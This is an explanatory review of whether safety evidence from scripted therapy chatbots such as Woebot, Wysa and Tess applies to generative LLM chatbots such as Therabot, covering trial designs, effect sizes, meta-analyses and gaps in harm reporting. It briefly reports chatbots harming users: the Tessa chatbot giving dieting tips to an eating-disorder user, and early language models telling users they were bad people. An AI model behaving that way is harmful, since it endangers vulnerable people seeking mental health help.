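# Does Safety Evidence from Scripted Therapy Chatbots Apply to Generative Ones?

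## What are scripted and generative therapy chatbots?

A therapy chatbot is a program that holds a typed conversation with someone about low mood, anxiety or a similar problem, usually on a phone and without a clinician taking part. The term covers two different kinds of software. In a scripted chatbot, called "rule-based" in many papers, people wrote every reply in advance, and the software only chooses which one to show. In a generative chatbot, a large language model (LLM) composes each reply during the conversation. An LLM is a program trained on large amounts of text to produce new text word by word.

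Most of the older safety evidence comes from scripted chatbots, but users have moved to generative ones, often general-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT that were not built for therapy. *Toward a Living Meta-Framework for Evaluating Generative AI in Mental Health* (Golden and Aboujaoude, 2026) cites a nationally representative survey from late 2025 in which 19.2% of US adolescents and young adults had used AI chatbots for mental health advice, most of them without telling anyone. Whether the older evidence applies to generative chatbots depends a good deal on how each kind works.

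Both kinds of chatbot often take their content from cognitive behavioral therapy (CBT), a structured talking treatment that works on the links between what people think, feel and do. Suppose a student fails an exam and concludes "I'm worthless." A CBT therapist would help the student name the error in reasoning, which therapists call a cognitive distortion (here, something like black-or-white thinking), look at the evidence for and against the conclusion, and write down a fairer thought, perhaps "I failed one exam and I have passed others." Because the exercise has set steps, it is comparatively easy to turn into software.

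### One message through each kind

Suppose the student types "I failed my exam and I'm worthless" into Woebot, probably the best-known scripted chatbot.

The software first sorts the message. Woebot Health (2024) said its classifiers looked for the user's problem and mood, what the user was doing, whether the user had strayed from the prompts, and whether the wording was concerning. In a later research version of Woebot, concerning language meant clear intent to harm oneself or others, or a mention of having recently done so. The student's message contains neither, so the software would probably not flag it and would label it as something like low mood plus a problem at school. In the company's example, a user worries that coworkers dislike them. The chatbot names two categories (stress or anxiety, and a relationship problem) and asks whether that sounds right.

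If the student confirms, the chatbot uses the labels to choose a branch of a decision tree, a map of the conversation in which each point has a piece of text and a limited set of next steps. Fitzpatrick, Darcy and Vierhile (2017) describe the original Woebot this way in *Delivering Cognitive Behavior Therapy to Young Adults With Symptoms of Depression*. Woebot used language processing at particular points in the tree to decide where the conversation went next, but the tree was the same for every participant, whatever they typed.

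For this student, the branch would likely lead to a thought-challenging exercise, in which the user writes down the negative thought, identifies the distortions in it, and rewrites it. When a writer for Scientific American told Woebot about panicking over a deadline, it replied with "Can you spot any catastrophizing in your thought", followed by the writer's own sentence. Woebot inserts the user's words into a reply that is otherwise prewritten. Staff writers at Woebot Health wrote every line, and clinicians reviewed it. For programs meant for clinical use, the company also rated how closely the lines followed established treatment. Woebot's introduction to new users compared it to a "choose your own adventure self-help book", which seems accurate.

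Scripted chatbots make mistakes because the sorting step is statistical. For CBS News' *Can AI help fill the therapist shortage?*, the physician Jon LaPook typed that he couldn't do anything about it now and would "jump that bridge" when he came to it. Woebot offered helplines, but it didn't when he typed only the part about the bridge. When a scripted chatbot makes a sorting mistake, it sends the wrong reply, but still one that clinicians have read. This design also makes the replies repetitive. The Scientific American writer found that Woebot and its competitor Wysa replied in much the same way whatever the worry was.

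A generative chatbot composes each reply during the conversation instead of using prewritten ones. Researchers at Dartmouth College built and tested one called Therabot. According to *GenAI chatbots can treat clinical level mental health symptoms*, a review of Therabot's trial on the research blog The Mental Elf, the software joins a prompt, the conversation so far and the user's latest message, and sends the combined text to the LLM. (A prompt here is typically a block of standing instructions.) The model then computes how likely each word or piece of a word is to come next. The software picks one of the likely candidates, adds it to the text, and repeats the calculation until the reply is complete. For the exam message, the reply might be: "That sounds like a painful result. One exam went badly, and now it feels like a verdict on you. What would you tell a friend who had failed it?"

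Nobody writes a generative chatbot's replies, and in ordinary use nobody reads them before the user does. The same message may get a different reply the next day, because the software usually picks among the likely words partly at random. Developers can make some replies more likely by training the model further, as Therabot's team did with mental health dialogues curated by experts, or by adding instructions such as "do not diagnose" to every prompt. Neither method fixes the wording of any reply. Even Therabot's emergency reply is new text each time. In *The Generative AI Therapy Chatbot Will See You Now*, the Therabot researcher Nicholas Jacobson told Hepburn that the crisis response is "generative, not structured", and that it appears alongside a flashing button for emergency lines while a member of staff calls or texts the user.

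Jacobson argues that this looseness is worth accepting because people's problems overlap. For example, someone may drink at parties to dull social anxiety. A scripted program has to address the drinking and the anxiety one after the other, while a generative one can address both in the same reply.

A hybrid chatbot uses a language model for some steps and fixed rules or prewritten text for the rest. Campellone, Flom and colleagues (2025) tested a hybrid version of Woebot in *Safety and User Experience of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Digital Mental Health Intervention*. A language model wrote text within an otherwise fixed program, and software checked the model's inputs and outputs.

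### How trials measure improvement

People with depression or anxiety often get somewhat better without any treatment, so a before-and-after comparison makes almost any product look better than it is. A randomized controlled trial avoids this problem by randomly assigning people to groups and giving the product to only one group. Random assignment tends to balance other differences between the groups, so a gap in outcomes at the end is reasonable evidence that the product caused it. In the first Woebot trial, Fitzpatrick and colleagues used a computer to give each of 70 students an equal chance of getting Woebot or a link to a government ebook about depression in college students.

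The students with the ebook were the control group. An ebook also gives people information, so better results with the chatbot suggest that it offers something beyond information. A waitlist control, whose members receive nothing until the trial ends, is easier to outperform. Golden and Aboujaoude point out that it cannot separate a treatment's effect from the effects of expecting to improve and getting attention. Some control is still far better than none, because people can improve without the chatbot. In the Therabot trial, people on the waitlist improved by 2.63 points on a standard depression score within four weeks, compared with 6.13 points for people with the chatbot.

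That score was the PHQ-9 (Patient Health Questionnaire), which is common in this literature. It asks how often in the past two weeks a person has had each of nine symptoms, such as little interest or pleasure in doing things. Each answer scores from 0 (not at all) to 3 (nearly every day), so totals run from 0 to 27. *App-based conversational agents for tinnitus distress and mental health* (Jackson, Yeates and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual cut-offs as 5 for mild depression, 10 for moderate, 15 for moderately severe and 20 for severe. A drop of five points or more in one person generally counts as clinically meaningful. The GAD-7 measures anxiety in the same way, with seven questions and a maximum score of 21. People fill in both forms themselves, so knowing which group they are in can affect their answers.

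Different trials use different questionnaires, so researchers convert the difference between groups into an effect size. The most common is Cohen's *d*, which is the difference between the two group averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual scores vary. In the first Woebot trial, the chatbot group finished with an average PHQ-9 score of 11.14 and the ebook group with 13.67, a difference of 2.53 points. Fitzpatrick and colleagues report *d* = 0.44, which implies a standard deviation of about 5.75 points (2.53 ÷ 5.75 = 0.44). By a common rule of thumb, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

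An effect size such as *d* describes averages, and a group's average can improve while two or three of its members get much worse. Trial staff therefore have to look for harm separately, and a good *d* doesn't show that they did.

### From Woebot to Therabot

*Large language models for psychosocial risk assessment* (2026) traces chatbots to ELIZA, a program from 1966, after which developers spent decades working with prewritten text and if–then rules. Woebot, which launched on Facebook Messenger in 2017, follows the same approach. Its founder, Alison Darcy, was also an author of the first trial. The company counted 1.5 million users by the time of the CBS News report.

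Wysa also began as a scripted chatbot and has since added generative AI inside a fixed framework. A team including the psychologist Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft designed another chatbot, Tessa, to help prevent eating disorders. Tessa was meant to be a closed system that could give only advice its programmers had anticipated. The National Eating Disorders Association removed Tessa from its website after the chatbot gave a user dieting tips.

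Language models good enough to hold a conversation arrived with GPT-3 in 2020 and reached the public with ChatGPT in November 2022. In an essay, Woebot Health at first called the technology impressive but "not yet ready for use in mental healthcare", partly because models make up facts and partly because some had told users that they were bad people. But by October 2023 the company was recruiting for its own trial of a partly generative Woebot. Results from the Therabot trial followed in March 2025. Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) calls that study the first clinical trial of a generative therapy chatbot, which is fair if the Woebot trial counts as a test of a hybrid.

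In April 2025, Woebot Health told users by email that it would retire the Woebot app on June 30, according to HLTH's *Woebot Health Is Shutting Down Its App* (2025). Aguilar (2025), in *What a therapy bot shutdown says about AI regulation*, reports that the main reason Darcy gave the health news outlet STAT was the cost and difficulty of meeting the requirements of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US regulator of medical devices, for permission to market the product. That trouble began before the company tried to add generative features. When it did try, it faced a second problem, because the FDA had not told developers how to test and validate products based on LLMs. Darcy kept a team of nine to build something new that would avoid FDA regulation.

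Golden and Aboujaoude point to a broad preference for more adaptive, generative systems as a further cause. This is plausible, but it is their interpretation, and Darcy's explanation, as Aguilar reports it, concerns regulation. Either way, a chatbot with several published trials left the market while general-purpose chatbots, which mostly make no medical claims, kept gaining users.

### What it would mean for the evidence to transfer

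Evidence about a chatbot applies directly only to the version that researchers tested. For example, a trial by Jackson and colleagues, published in April 2026, compared two chatbots that people can no longer download in the form tested. Woebot had closed in June 2025, and the other had been relaunched under a new name as a second version.

Transfer, the use of evidence gathered on one system to support a claim about a different one, is routine in medicine. The maker of a generic drug does not have to repeat the original trials if it can show that its copy delivers the same amount of the same substance into the blood at the same rate. Transfer depends on an argument that the two products are alike in whatever made the first one work. For chatbots, it is much less clear what has to match, and the answer may depend on which evidence the maker wants to use.

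Whether evidence of benefit from a scripted chatbot applies to a generative one depends on why the scripted one helped. If the students in the first Woebot trial felt better because they practiced challenging their thoughts, it is reasonable to expect some of the same benefit from a generative chatbot that reliably leads people through the same exercise. However, a model that composes its replies may drift away from the exercise. If the students felt better because something checked in on them every day or two, it might be just as reasonable to expect some benefit from a generative chatbot that does the same.

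Applying evidence of harmlessness from scripted chatbots to generative ones requires a separate argument about why so little went wrong. One possible explanation is that people had written and checked every reply. If that is the main reason, similarities between the two kinds of chatbot don't justify applying the evidence, because generative chatbots lack this safeguard. Other explanations could apply to both kinds. Trials tend to be short, and some exclude the people at highest risk. Campellone and colleagues, for example, excluded anyone with a suicidal plan or intent, or with a suicide attempt in the past year. A generative chatbot tested under the same conditions would share those advantages, but neither kind would have them if it were open to everybody at all hours.

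Regulatory permission covers a particular product and its intended use, meaning the medical purpose its maker claims for it. It does not extend to another product just because both are chatbots that use CBT. In the US, however, a maker can get permission to sell a device, called 510(k) clearance, by showing that the device is as safe and effective as one already legally on the market. Some lesser forms of recognition are easy to mistake for permission. In 2021, the FDA gave a Woebot Health product for postpartum depression its Breakthrough Device designation, which gives a maker closer contact with the agency and priority in review, but no right to sell.

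## What did randomized trials of scripted chatbots find?

A fair number of randomized trials have tested scripted chatbots. Sohn, Ha and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic review and meta analysis of chatbots*, found 39 trials of mental health chatbots up to October 2025, and in 31 of them the chatbot only retrieved stored replies. Together, the trials suggest a small improvement in depression over a few weeks and a less certain improvement in anxiety. However, they differ a lot in whom they enrolled and what they compared the chatbot with.

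### Woebot

Fitzpatrick and colleagues recruited for the first Woebot trial in early 2017 by posting a flyer on a US university community's social media pages. Of the 204 people who registered, 115 confirmed by email, and the researchers excluded 45 of those as bots, often because their addresses and answers were nearly identical. Of the remaining 70 students, 34 got Woebot for two weeks and 36 got the ebook. The eligibility rules listed no exclusion for suicidal thoughts, but students in the Woebot group who mentioned suicide or self-harm automatically received helpline numbers. Nearly half of the participants scored as moderately severe or severe for depression, and about three-quarters scored as severe for anxiety.

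Woebot outperformed the ebook on depression (*d* = 0.44) but not on anxiety. The average GAD-7 score at the end was 17.35 with Woebot and 16.84 with the ebook. Among students who completed the trial, anxiety fell in both groups. The review *Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Healthcare* attributes this fall to Woebot (*P* = .004), but that *P* value is for the two groups combined, so it can't show that Woebot reduced anxiety more than the ebook did.

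Even the depression result is less certain than it looks, because 31% of the ebook group had dropped out by the end, compared with 9% of the Woebot group. The researchers estimated the missing scores from the available data, which works only if the students who left fared about as well as similar students who stayed. The estimate would overstate Woebot's benefit if students left the ebook group because they already felt better, and understate it if they left because they felt worse.

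The pattern of improvement is also odd. Within the Woebot group, the item on physical movement changed by far the most (*d* = 2.09), while the item on feeling down hardly changed (*d* = 0.14). I don't think practicing fairer thoughts would obviously produce that pattern.

The ebook also taught no CBT, so the researchers could not tell whether the conversation helped or the same exercises on paper would have worked as well. They did not follow the students after the trial ended.

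Later trials tested Woebot in other groups. Woebot Health and researchers at Stanford tested a version for substance use in 180 adults over eight weeks, with a waitlist control. Woebot Health reported the main result in *New RCT Shows Woebot Reduced Problematic Substance Use Occasions By One Third*. According to Veeva, which republishes trial registrations, the trial excluded people who were pregnant, had a history of severe drug or alcohol use, misused opioids without taking medication for it, or had attempted suicide or overdosed on opioids in the past year. People on the waitlist would have known they didn't have the app, although the trial was registered as double-blind. CED Clinic, a medical practice, summarizes another trial, in which 258 adults received either Woebot or educational material by email, which is a harder test than a waitlist. The Woebot group had fewer occasions of substance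 use.

The evidence in adolescents is thinner. Nicol, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chatbot-Delivered Cognitive Behavioral Therapy in Adolescents With Depression and Anxiety*, compared Woebot with a waitlist for 12 weeks, while both groups continued usual care from a primary care clinician. The trial had 17 participants, and the main analysis was at four weeks. *Digital Conversational Agents for the Mental Health of Treatment-Seeking Youth*, a review, reports an effect of *d* = 0.98 for a pilot trial that appears to be this one. With 17 people divided about evenly, the 95% confidence interval would run from roughly zero to 2, so the true effect could be negligible or very large.

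The same review describes a four-week trial in which Woebot was "noninferior" to a CBT group led by a clinician. This is probably the trial that Chiauzzi, Robinson and colleagues (2023), a team mostly from Woebot Health, planned in *A Relational Agent Intervention for Adolescents Seeking Mental Health Treatment*. To show noninferiority, researchers normally decide in advance how much worse the new treatment can acceptably be, then rule out a larger difference. The review reports neither a significance test nor an effect size, so the safest conclusion is that the two groups appeared to improve by similar amounts on average.

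A 2023 trial of Woebot enrolled 192 women from the general postpartum population for six weeks, without requiring them to have symptoms. Sohn and colleagues group it with other trials in nonclinical samples, where the average effect on depression was close to zero. *Woebot for Postpartum Mood and Anxiety* (Ajayi, Kueper and colleagues) reports another postpartum trial. It was published in October 2026, more than a year after the app closed and nine years after the first Woebot trial. Its stated aims were still typical of an early-stage study: to test feasibility, acceptability and preliminary efficacy.

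### Wysa and Tess

Meinert, Milne-Ives and colleagues (2026), in *Real-World Testing of an Artificial Intelligence Conversational Agent as an Early Intervention*, tested a version of Wysa that drew on a fixed library of content. The participants were patients in London waiting for talking therapy from the National Health Service. The researchers needed 393 people to have a good chance of detecting a two-point difference on the PHQ-9 depression scale, and planned for 480 to allow for dropout. They screened 2,161 patients, randomly assigned 76, and had follow-up data for 46, of whom 30 had Wysa and 16 did not. After 12 weeks, average depression scores had fallen by 2.62 points with Wysa and 2.59 points without it.

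The trial was too small to show that Wysa doesn't work, even though the two groups' averages were nearly identical. After adjustment for starting scores, the control group did better by 0.28 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.8 points in Wysa's favor to 3.4 points against it. That range includes the two-point benefit the researchers had hoped to detect. Both groups also had about six sessions of ordinary therapy during the trial, and 12 of the 30 people given Wysa never used it. Either could have hidden a benefit. All four patients interviewed found the chatbot's conversation limited and repetitive.

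Tess, a chatbot from the company X2AI, had different results in two groups of students. *Clinical Efficacy, Therapeutic Mechanisms, and Implementation Features of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Based Chatbots* reports that in the first trial, which had 75 participants in the US, students who used Tess for two to four weeks had significantly lower depression and anxiety. Klos, Escoredo and colleagues (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence–Based Chatbot for Anxiety and Depression in University Students*, then ran an eight-week pilot in Argentina, with a book about depression as the control. According to Du, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *The Efficacy of Rule-Based Versus Large Language Model-Based Chatbots in Alleviating Symptoms*, the Argentine students did not improve. Culture may be the reason, as Du and colleagues suggest, but the trials also differed in length, and two small trials can easily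 have different results by chance.

Company staff helped write many of these papers. Woebot's founder co-wrote the paper on the first trial, although Stanford collected all the data except usage figures. Woebot Health staff co-wrote the 2026 postpartum paper, X2AI staff co-wrote the Argentine one, and the London team included someone from Wysa. Despite this involvement, neither the Argentine trial nor the London one found a benefit. University teams have also tested chatbots. For example, in *Effectiveness of a Web-based and Mobile Therapy Chatbot*, Karkosz, Szymański and colleagues (2024) tried Fido, a Polish-language CBT chatbot, with 81 young adults for two weeks.

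### Pooled effects for scripted and LLM chatbots

Most of these trials are too small to support firm conclusions alone, so researchers combine them in meta-analyses, which calculate a weighted average of the effects. Du and colleagues ran separate meta-analyses of nine studies of rule-based chatbots and six of LLM chatbots. They measured effects using Hedges' *g*, which is Cohen's *d* with a slight correction for small samples. Positive values mean the chatbot group improved more.

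| Outcome | Type of chatbot | Studies | Effect (*g*) | 95% confidence interval | *P* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depression | Scripted | 8 | 0.266 | 0.020 to 0.512 | .04 |
| Depression | LLM | 3 | 0.407 | −0.734 to 1.550 | .17 |
| Anxiety | Scripted | 8 | 0.147 | −0.073 to 0.367 | .15 |
| Anxiety | LLM | 5 | 0.711 | −0.334 to 1.760 | .13 |

If the standard deviation is about 5.75 PHQ-9 points, as in the first Woebot trial, an effect of 0.266 is about 1.5 points on the 27-point scale, with an interval from 0.1 to 2.9 points. The estimate for LLM chatbots is larger, about 2.3 points, but its interval runs from 4.2 points worse than the control to 8.9 points better.

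The numbers don't support the conclusion that scripted chatbots work for depression and LLM chatbots don't. A *P* value of .17 means that if LLM chatbots had no effect, chance would produce an average at least this far from zero about 17% of the time, not that there is a 17% probability they have no effect. Much of the uncertainty comes from having only three studies. A 95% interval extends about two standard errors to each side of the average when there are many studies, but at least 4.3 when there are three, because three results are too few to estimate precisely how much results vary.

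Comparing the two types requires testing the difference between them. Du and colleagues found that the effect on depression was 0.095 lower for scripted chatbots than for LLM chatbots, with an interval from 0.754 lower to 0.565 higher. LLM chatbots could therefore be much better, much worse, or about the same.

The two sets of studies also had different aims. Of the six LLM studies, two tested chatbots that prepared patients for surgery, one tested a chatbot that supported breastfeeding mothers, one compared ChatGPT with mindfulness in older adults, and one compared a chatbot with a nurse hotline. Only the Therabot trial tested a purpose-built therapy chatbot in people with clinical-level symptoms. Two of the six studies were not randomized. Three compared the chatbot with nurses or doctors, which is a much harder test than the comparisons with waitlists and books in most scripted chatbot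 trials.

The average for scripted chatbots also leaves out some trials. Du and colleagues searched for papers from 2020 onward, so they missed the first Woebot and Tess trials. The only Woebot trial they included is the one with 17 adolescents. The Argentine Tess trial is in their anxiety average but not their depression average, perhaps because Klos and colleagues compared depression scores by rank instead of by average. The lower end of the interval for depression is so close to zero that one more trial without a benefit might have made the result nonsignificant.

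Other meta-analyses don't consistently favor generative or retrieval-based chatbots either. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of AI-based conversational agents for promoting mental health* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) found larger effects on distress for generative chatbots than for retrieval-based ones. *The Effectiveness of AI Chatbots in Alleviating Mental Distress*, which covers adolescents and young adults, found the most reliable effect on depression for retrieval-based chatbots and a possibly large but very uncertain effect for generative ones. Sohn and colleagues found no significant difference between the two types.

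These comparisons depend on how reviewers classify each chatbot, and reviewers sometimes disagree. Sohn and colleagues count XiaoNan, a Chinese chatbot for students with depression, as generative, while Du and colleagues count it as rule-based. Sohn and colleagues' generative group also includes a trial from 2021, before ChatGPT, so even a clear result for that group might not apply to current LLMs.

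### How large and how reliable is the benefit?

Estimates of the average effect on depression have varied, partly because each team pooled different trials. In 2020, Abd-Alrazaq, Rababeh and colleagues could combine only four randomized trials in *Effectiveness and Safety of Using Chatbots to Improve Mental Health*. They found an effect of 0.55 in favor of chatbots but judged it too small to matter clinically because it was below their threshold of 4.7. This seems to be a mistake, because the effect is in standard deviations and the threshold is in questionnaire points. The threshold equals half a standard deviation, so the effect would just exceed it.

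In 2023, Li and colleagues estimated an effect of 0.64 on depression and found no significant effect on anxiety. A larger analysis by Sohn and colleagues found effects of 0.31 (0.17 to 0.46) on depression, based on 38 trials and 7,401 people, and 0.28 (0.05 to 0.51) on anxiety. By contrast, *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression* reports essentially no effect on anxiety across eight studies. *Efficacy, User Engagement, and Acceptability of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Oriented Psychological Chatbots* reports an effect of 0.55 on depression across 27 trials but rates the certainty of that evidence as low.

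Pooling trials can also introduce errors. *Therapeutic Interaction Features of AI Chatbots in Depression Interventions* combines 11 trials and finds an average effect of 0.46. Leaving out the first Woebot trial reduces heterogeneity, the share of variation between trials that chance doesn't explain, from 87% to 60%. This is puzzling because that trial's effect of 0.44 is close to the average and shouldn't add much variation. One possible explanation is that someone mistook the standard errors Fitzpatrick and colleagues printed beside the trial's averages for standard deviations, which are much larger. That mistake would produce an effect of more than 3.

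Sohn and colleagues rated 35 of the 39 trials as having a high risk of bias, chiefly because participants knew which group they were in and scored their own symptoms. They also found signs of publication bias for depression, meaning that small trials with disappointing results may not have been published. Both problems would tend to make chatbots look more effective than they are.

The choice of control matters too. In the analysis by Du and colleagues, scripted chatbots had an effect of 0.288 on depression against no treatment and 0.237 against self-help books. Only the first was significant, and Du and colleagues conclude that the benefit comes mainly from structured interaction and not just from information. But the two effects are similar, and the interval for the comparison with books runs from −0.978 to 1.451, which is too wide to show whether a chatbot helps more than a book. *Efficacy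 of artificial intelligence-driven conversational agents (chatbots) for mental health promotion* reports two comparisons of the chatbot MYLO with a control group that also used a conversational program. MYLO had no reliable advantage, but two comparisons are limited evidence.

Benefit also seems to depend on how unwell people are. Sohn and colleagues found an effect on depression of 0.07 in nonclinical samples, 0.34 in people with milder symptoms and 0.64 in clinical samples. They caution that people with high scores tend to move back toward the average even without treatment. Random assignment should make that change similar in both groups, so a simpler explanation is that people with few symptoms have little room to improve. The 0.64 figure is not an estimate of what scripted chatbots do for severe depression, because the clinical samples include people with diabetes, irritable bowel syndrome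 and Parkinson's disease, as well as the trial of Therabot, a generative chatbot.

On this evidence, the maker of a scripted chatbot could reasonably claim that it modestly relieves depression in the short term, mostly for people with mild or moderate symptoms. The evidence that it relieves anxiety is weaker.

### Why the same trials show little about safety

Researchers often excluded the people for whom a bad reply would be most dangerous. The London trial of Wysa excluded anyone with suicidal ideation, recent psychosis, a personality disorder diagnosis, or a score above 15 on the PHQ-9 or GAD-7. Meinert and colleagues estimate that only about 100 of the service's 800 monthly referrals met the trial's criteria. Du and colleagues also excluded people at risk of suicide from their meta-analysis.

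Screening also assesses people only on the day they enroll. During the London trial, Wysa's software flagged suicidal language from one participant, and four participants, possibly including that person, used the app's urgent-help function.

The first Woebot trial did not list suicidal thoughts as a reason for exclusion, but only 34 students received Woebot, and they checked in about 12 times each. Those roughly 410 conversations are too few to reveal a rare but serious failure.

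Most trials were also short. In the studies that Du and colleagues pooled, people typically used the chatbot for one week to one month. A few trials in other reviews ran much longer, including a 12-month trial of a diabetes coach. Short trials may miss some of the benefit. The average effect of scripted chatbots on depression was 0.035 in trials under four weeks and 0.383 in trials of four to eight weeks, although neither effect was statistically significant. Short trials would also miss any harm that takes months to develop, and a trial without later follow-up can't show whether people relapse after they stop using the chatbot.

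Weak controls also limit the safety evidence. A large enough trial with a waitlist could show whether people given a chatbot get worse more often than people given nothing, but not whether the chatbot handles a frightened user as safely as a nurse or a crisis line would. When many participants barely use the chatbot, as in the London trial, their low use partly explains a lack of reported harm.

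## How well did those trials record harm?

A lack of reported harm also means little if the researchers didn't look for any. Reviews of digital mental health trials in general, and of chatbot trials in particular, found that most papers gave no usable count of harms.

### What a trial should record

An adverse event is any unwanted health event during a trial, whether or not the product caused it. Suppose a participant in a chatbot trial takes an overdose and spends two nights in hospital. Whether readers learn about it depends on a series of decisions, some of which the researchers should make before the trial begins.

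Researchers should define in advance which events they will count, so that nobody decides after seeing the results. They should then ask every participant in both groups the same questions at the same times. When they learn of an event, such as an overdose, they grade its seriousness. An event is serious if it involves, for example, death, danger to life or hospital admission. An overdose that puts someone in hospital is therefore serious, while a panic attack at home usually isn't, however distressing. Someone then judges whether the chatbot caused the event or contributed to it, which would make it device-related. Ideally, this person doesn't know which group the participant was in. Finally, the researchers report the number of events in each group.

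The *CONSORT 2025 statement*, the current checklist for reporting randomized trials, says a paper should explain how the researchers defined and assessed harms, and should list all harms or unintended events in each group. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* (Hopewell, Chan and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes harms that researchers assess systematically from harms that participants mention unprompted, and advises caution in interpreting the unprompted reports.

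That caution matters a lot for chatbots, because participants may never speak to staff. Hall, Gómez Bergin and Rennick-Egglestone (2024), in *Research Into Digital Health Intervention for Mental Health*, note that people in online trials are unlikely to report adverse events unprompted, even if they have a way to do so. Someone just out of hospital may not think the people running an app trial need to know, and someone who feels much worse may stop answering.

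Researchers need counts of harm from both the treatment and control groups because people with depression or anxiety often have bad weeks whatever treatment they get. *Effects of a Self-Guided Transdiagnostic Smartphone App on Patient Empowerment* reports a trial in which 22.7% of the app group and 24.4% of the control group had suicidal thoughts at follow-up. Without the control group's figure, the app group's would look alarming.

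Comparing a treatment group with a control group can also reveal harm that, in any single patient, could be mistaken for part of the illness. *The recording of adverse events from psychological treatments in clinical trials* (Duggan, Parry and colleagues, 2014) describes a British trial of a talking treatment for people with personality disorder. In 2012, the committee monitoring the data saw more overdoses, self-harm and suicide attempts in the treatment group than in the control group. The trial's overseers could not rule out the treatment as the cause, so they stopped recruitment.

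### What reviewers found

For *Identifying and Categorizing Adverse Events in Trials of Digital Mental Health Interventions*, Gómez Bergin, Valentine and colleagues (2023) searched ISRCTN, an international trial registry. Among 2,546 records, they found 23 completed trials that tested a digital treatment in people with a mental disorder and had published both a protocol and main results.

Sixteen of the 23 trials mentioned adverse events in the protocol, the results paper or an attached checklist, and the other seven never did. Only six reported actual events in the main results paper, while seven stated that there had been none and two put "not applicable". Six trials referred to the seriousness of events. The number that addressed whether events were related to the treatment is four in the review's abstract but five in its main text.

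The definition of an adverse event also varied between trials. Three used a symptom checklist, five listed fatal or life-threatening events along with various others, and one counted only deterioration on its main outcome measure. Reports of zero adverse events therefore aren't comparable between trials that used different definitions.

In-person contact with staff seems to have made trials more likely to mention adverse events. Nine of the 11 trials in which someone delivered or at least introduced the treatment in person mentioned them, compared with six of the 12 that offered only remote support or none, the group that would include a fully automated chatbot.

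The ISRCTN sample is small, and it covers websites, apps and virtual reality. *Methodological quality in randomised clinical trials of mental health apps* (Linardon, Xie and colleagues, 2025) examined 176 trials of apps for depression and anxiety from 2011 to 2023. Fewer than 35% reported adverse events. The odds that a trial reported them rose by about 32% with each year of publication, but the first Woebot trial dates from 2017, before much of that improvement.

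For *The Safety of Digital Mental Health Interventions*, Taher, Hsu and colleagues (2023) searched for studies using terms such as "safe", "harm" and "adverse event". Those terms should have favored studies concerned with safety, yet eight of the 23 studies they included collected no safety data.

*Effectiveness and Safety of Using Chatbots to Improve Mental Health*, a 2020 review, covered 12 studies, only two of which had assessed safety. One, a US trial, concluded that its chatbot was safe because users reported no harm, distress or worsening resulting from it. That conclusion relies on users to notice that they are worse and to identify the chatbot as the cause, which is hard even for a clinician. The other, a British trial of a program for fear of heights, reported no serious adverse events and no discomfort caused by the program.

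*Clinical Efficacy, Therapeutic Mechanisms, and Implementation Features of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Based Chatbots* includes a table of 14 studies published up to March 2025. The safety entry is "not reported" for 13 of them, including every study of Woebot, Wysa and Tess. The entry for the remaining study, a trial of the generative chatbot Therabot, mentions a crisis-detection protocol but gives no count of adverse events. The table may slightly understate how many papers reported on harm, since the reviewers were mainly interested in benefits and could have missed a sentence about it. More recently, Meinert and colleagues made safety a secondary outcome of their London trial of Wysa.

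Research on generative chatbots has the same problem. *Safety Mechanisms and Risk Mitigation in Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots*, a 2026 review, found only two studies with a formal process for monitoring adverse events, and none that defined adverse events.

### The same weakness in talking treatments

Researchers who tested chatbots mostly followed psychotherapy research in how they recorded harm. Duggan and colleagues examined 82 trials funded by the UK's National Institute for Health Research between 1995 and 2013. None of the final reports from the 14 completed trials of psychological treatments mentioned an adverse event.

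Some researchers seem to have assumed that talking therapy could do no harm. One protocol included the line "There is no evidence that CBT is harmful". Other researchers copied their definitions of adverse events from drug research. Among the protocols for psychological treatments that listed adverse events, 39% included birth defects, but only a few included self-harm or distress.

Newer protocols were better, with 17 of 30 for unfinished psychological trials mentioning adverse events. Drug trials have stricter rules, but their reporting of harm also has gaps. Hopewell and colleagues cite a review of 184 drug trials published in leading medical journals. Of these, 28% gave no details of how researchers had collected data on harms, and 89% did not report who decided whether the drug was responsible.

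Chatbot researchers therefore don't seem unusually careless, but the data on harm are still missing, and a chatbot trial has fewer other ways to detect it. A therapist who sees a patient every week has a decent chance of noticing that something is wrong, even if the protocol doesn't require them to check.

### How often do app users get worse?

Deterioration, a worsening of symptoms beyond a preset threshold, should be the easiest harm to count. Trials already collect questionnaires such as the PHQ-9 before and after treatment, so researchers only need to count the people whose scores rose by more than the threshold, but few do. *Internet- and mobile-based anxiety and depression interventions for children and adolescents* found deterioration rates in only three of the studies it reviewed (15.8%).

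Where researchers have counted how many people get worse, app users don't seem to do so more often than other people. In the self-guided app trial, depression scores had deteriorated at follow-up in 9.0% of the app group and 10.1% of the control group. For anxiety, the rates were 16.1% and 15.0%. *Feasibility and Preliminary Efficacy of Web-Based and Mobile Interventions*, a trial in working adults, reports deterioration rates of 1.1% to 8.9% during treatment, depending on the group and the questionnaire. The rates were largely the same with and without the programs. According to *Bridging the gap from medical to psychological safety assessment*, about 3–10% of psychotherapy patients deteriorate.

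Counting deterioration can also produce evidence in a product's favor. After eight weeks of the self-guided app trial, depression had worsened in 7.9% of the app group and 13.0% of the control group, a difference of borderline statistical significance. The app may have kept some people from getting worse.

Small trials can't tell us much about harm, though. *USleep*, a 2026 trial of audio features for sleep, found that sleep had reliably worsened for 10 of the 408 people who completed the follow-up. Of those 10, five had used the same feature and one was in the control group. That feature might make some people's sleep worse, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

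Missing participants are a bigger problem. The self-guided app trial had follow-up data on adverse events for only 211 of 523 people in the app group, compared with 307 of 522 in the control group. The 9.0% figure for depression comes from 19 of those 211. The true rate could be anywhere from 3.6%, if none of the missing 312 got worse, to 63%, if all of them did. Neither extreme is likely, but people who feel worse may well be more likely to miss follow-up.

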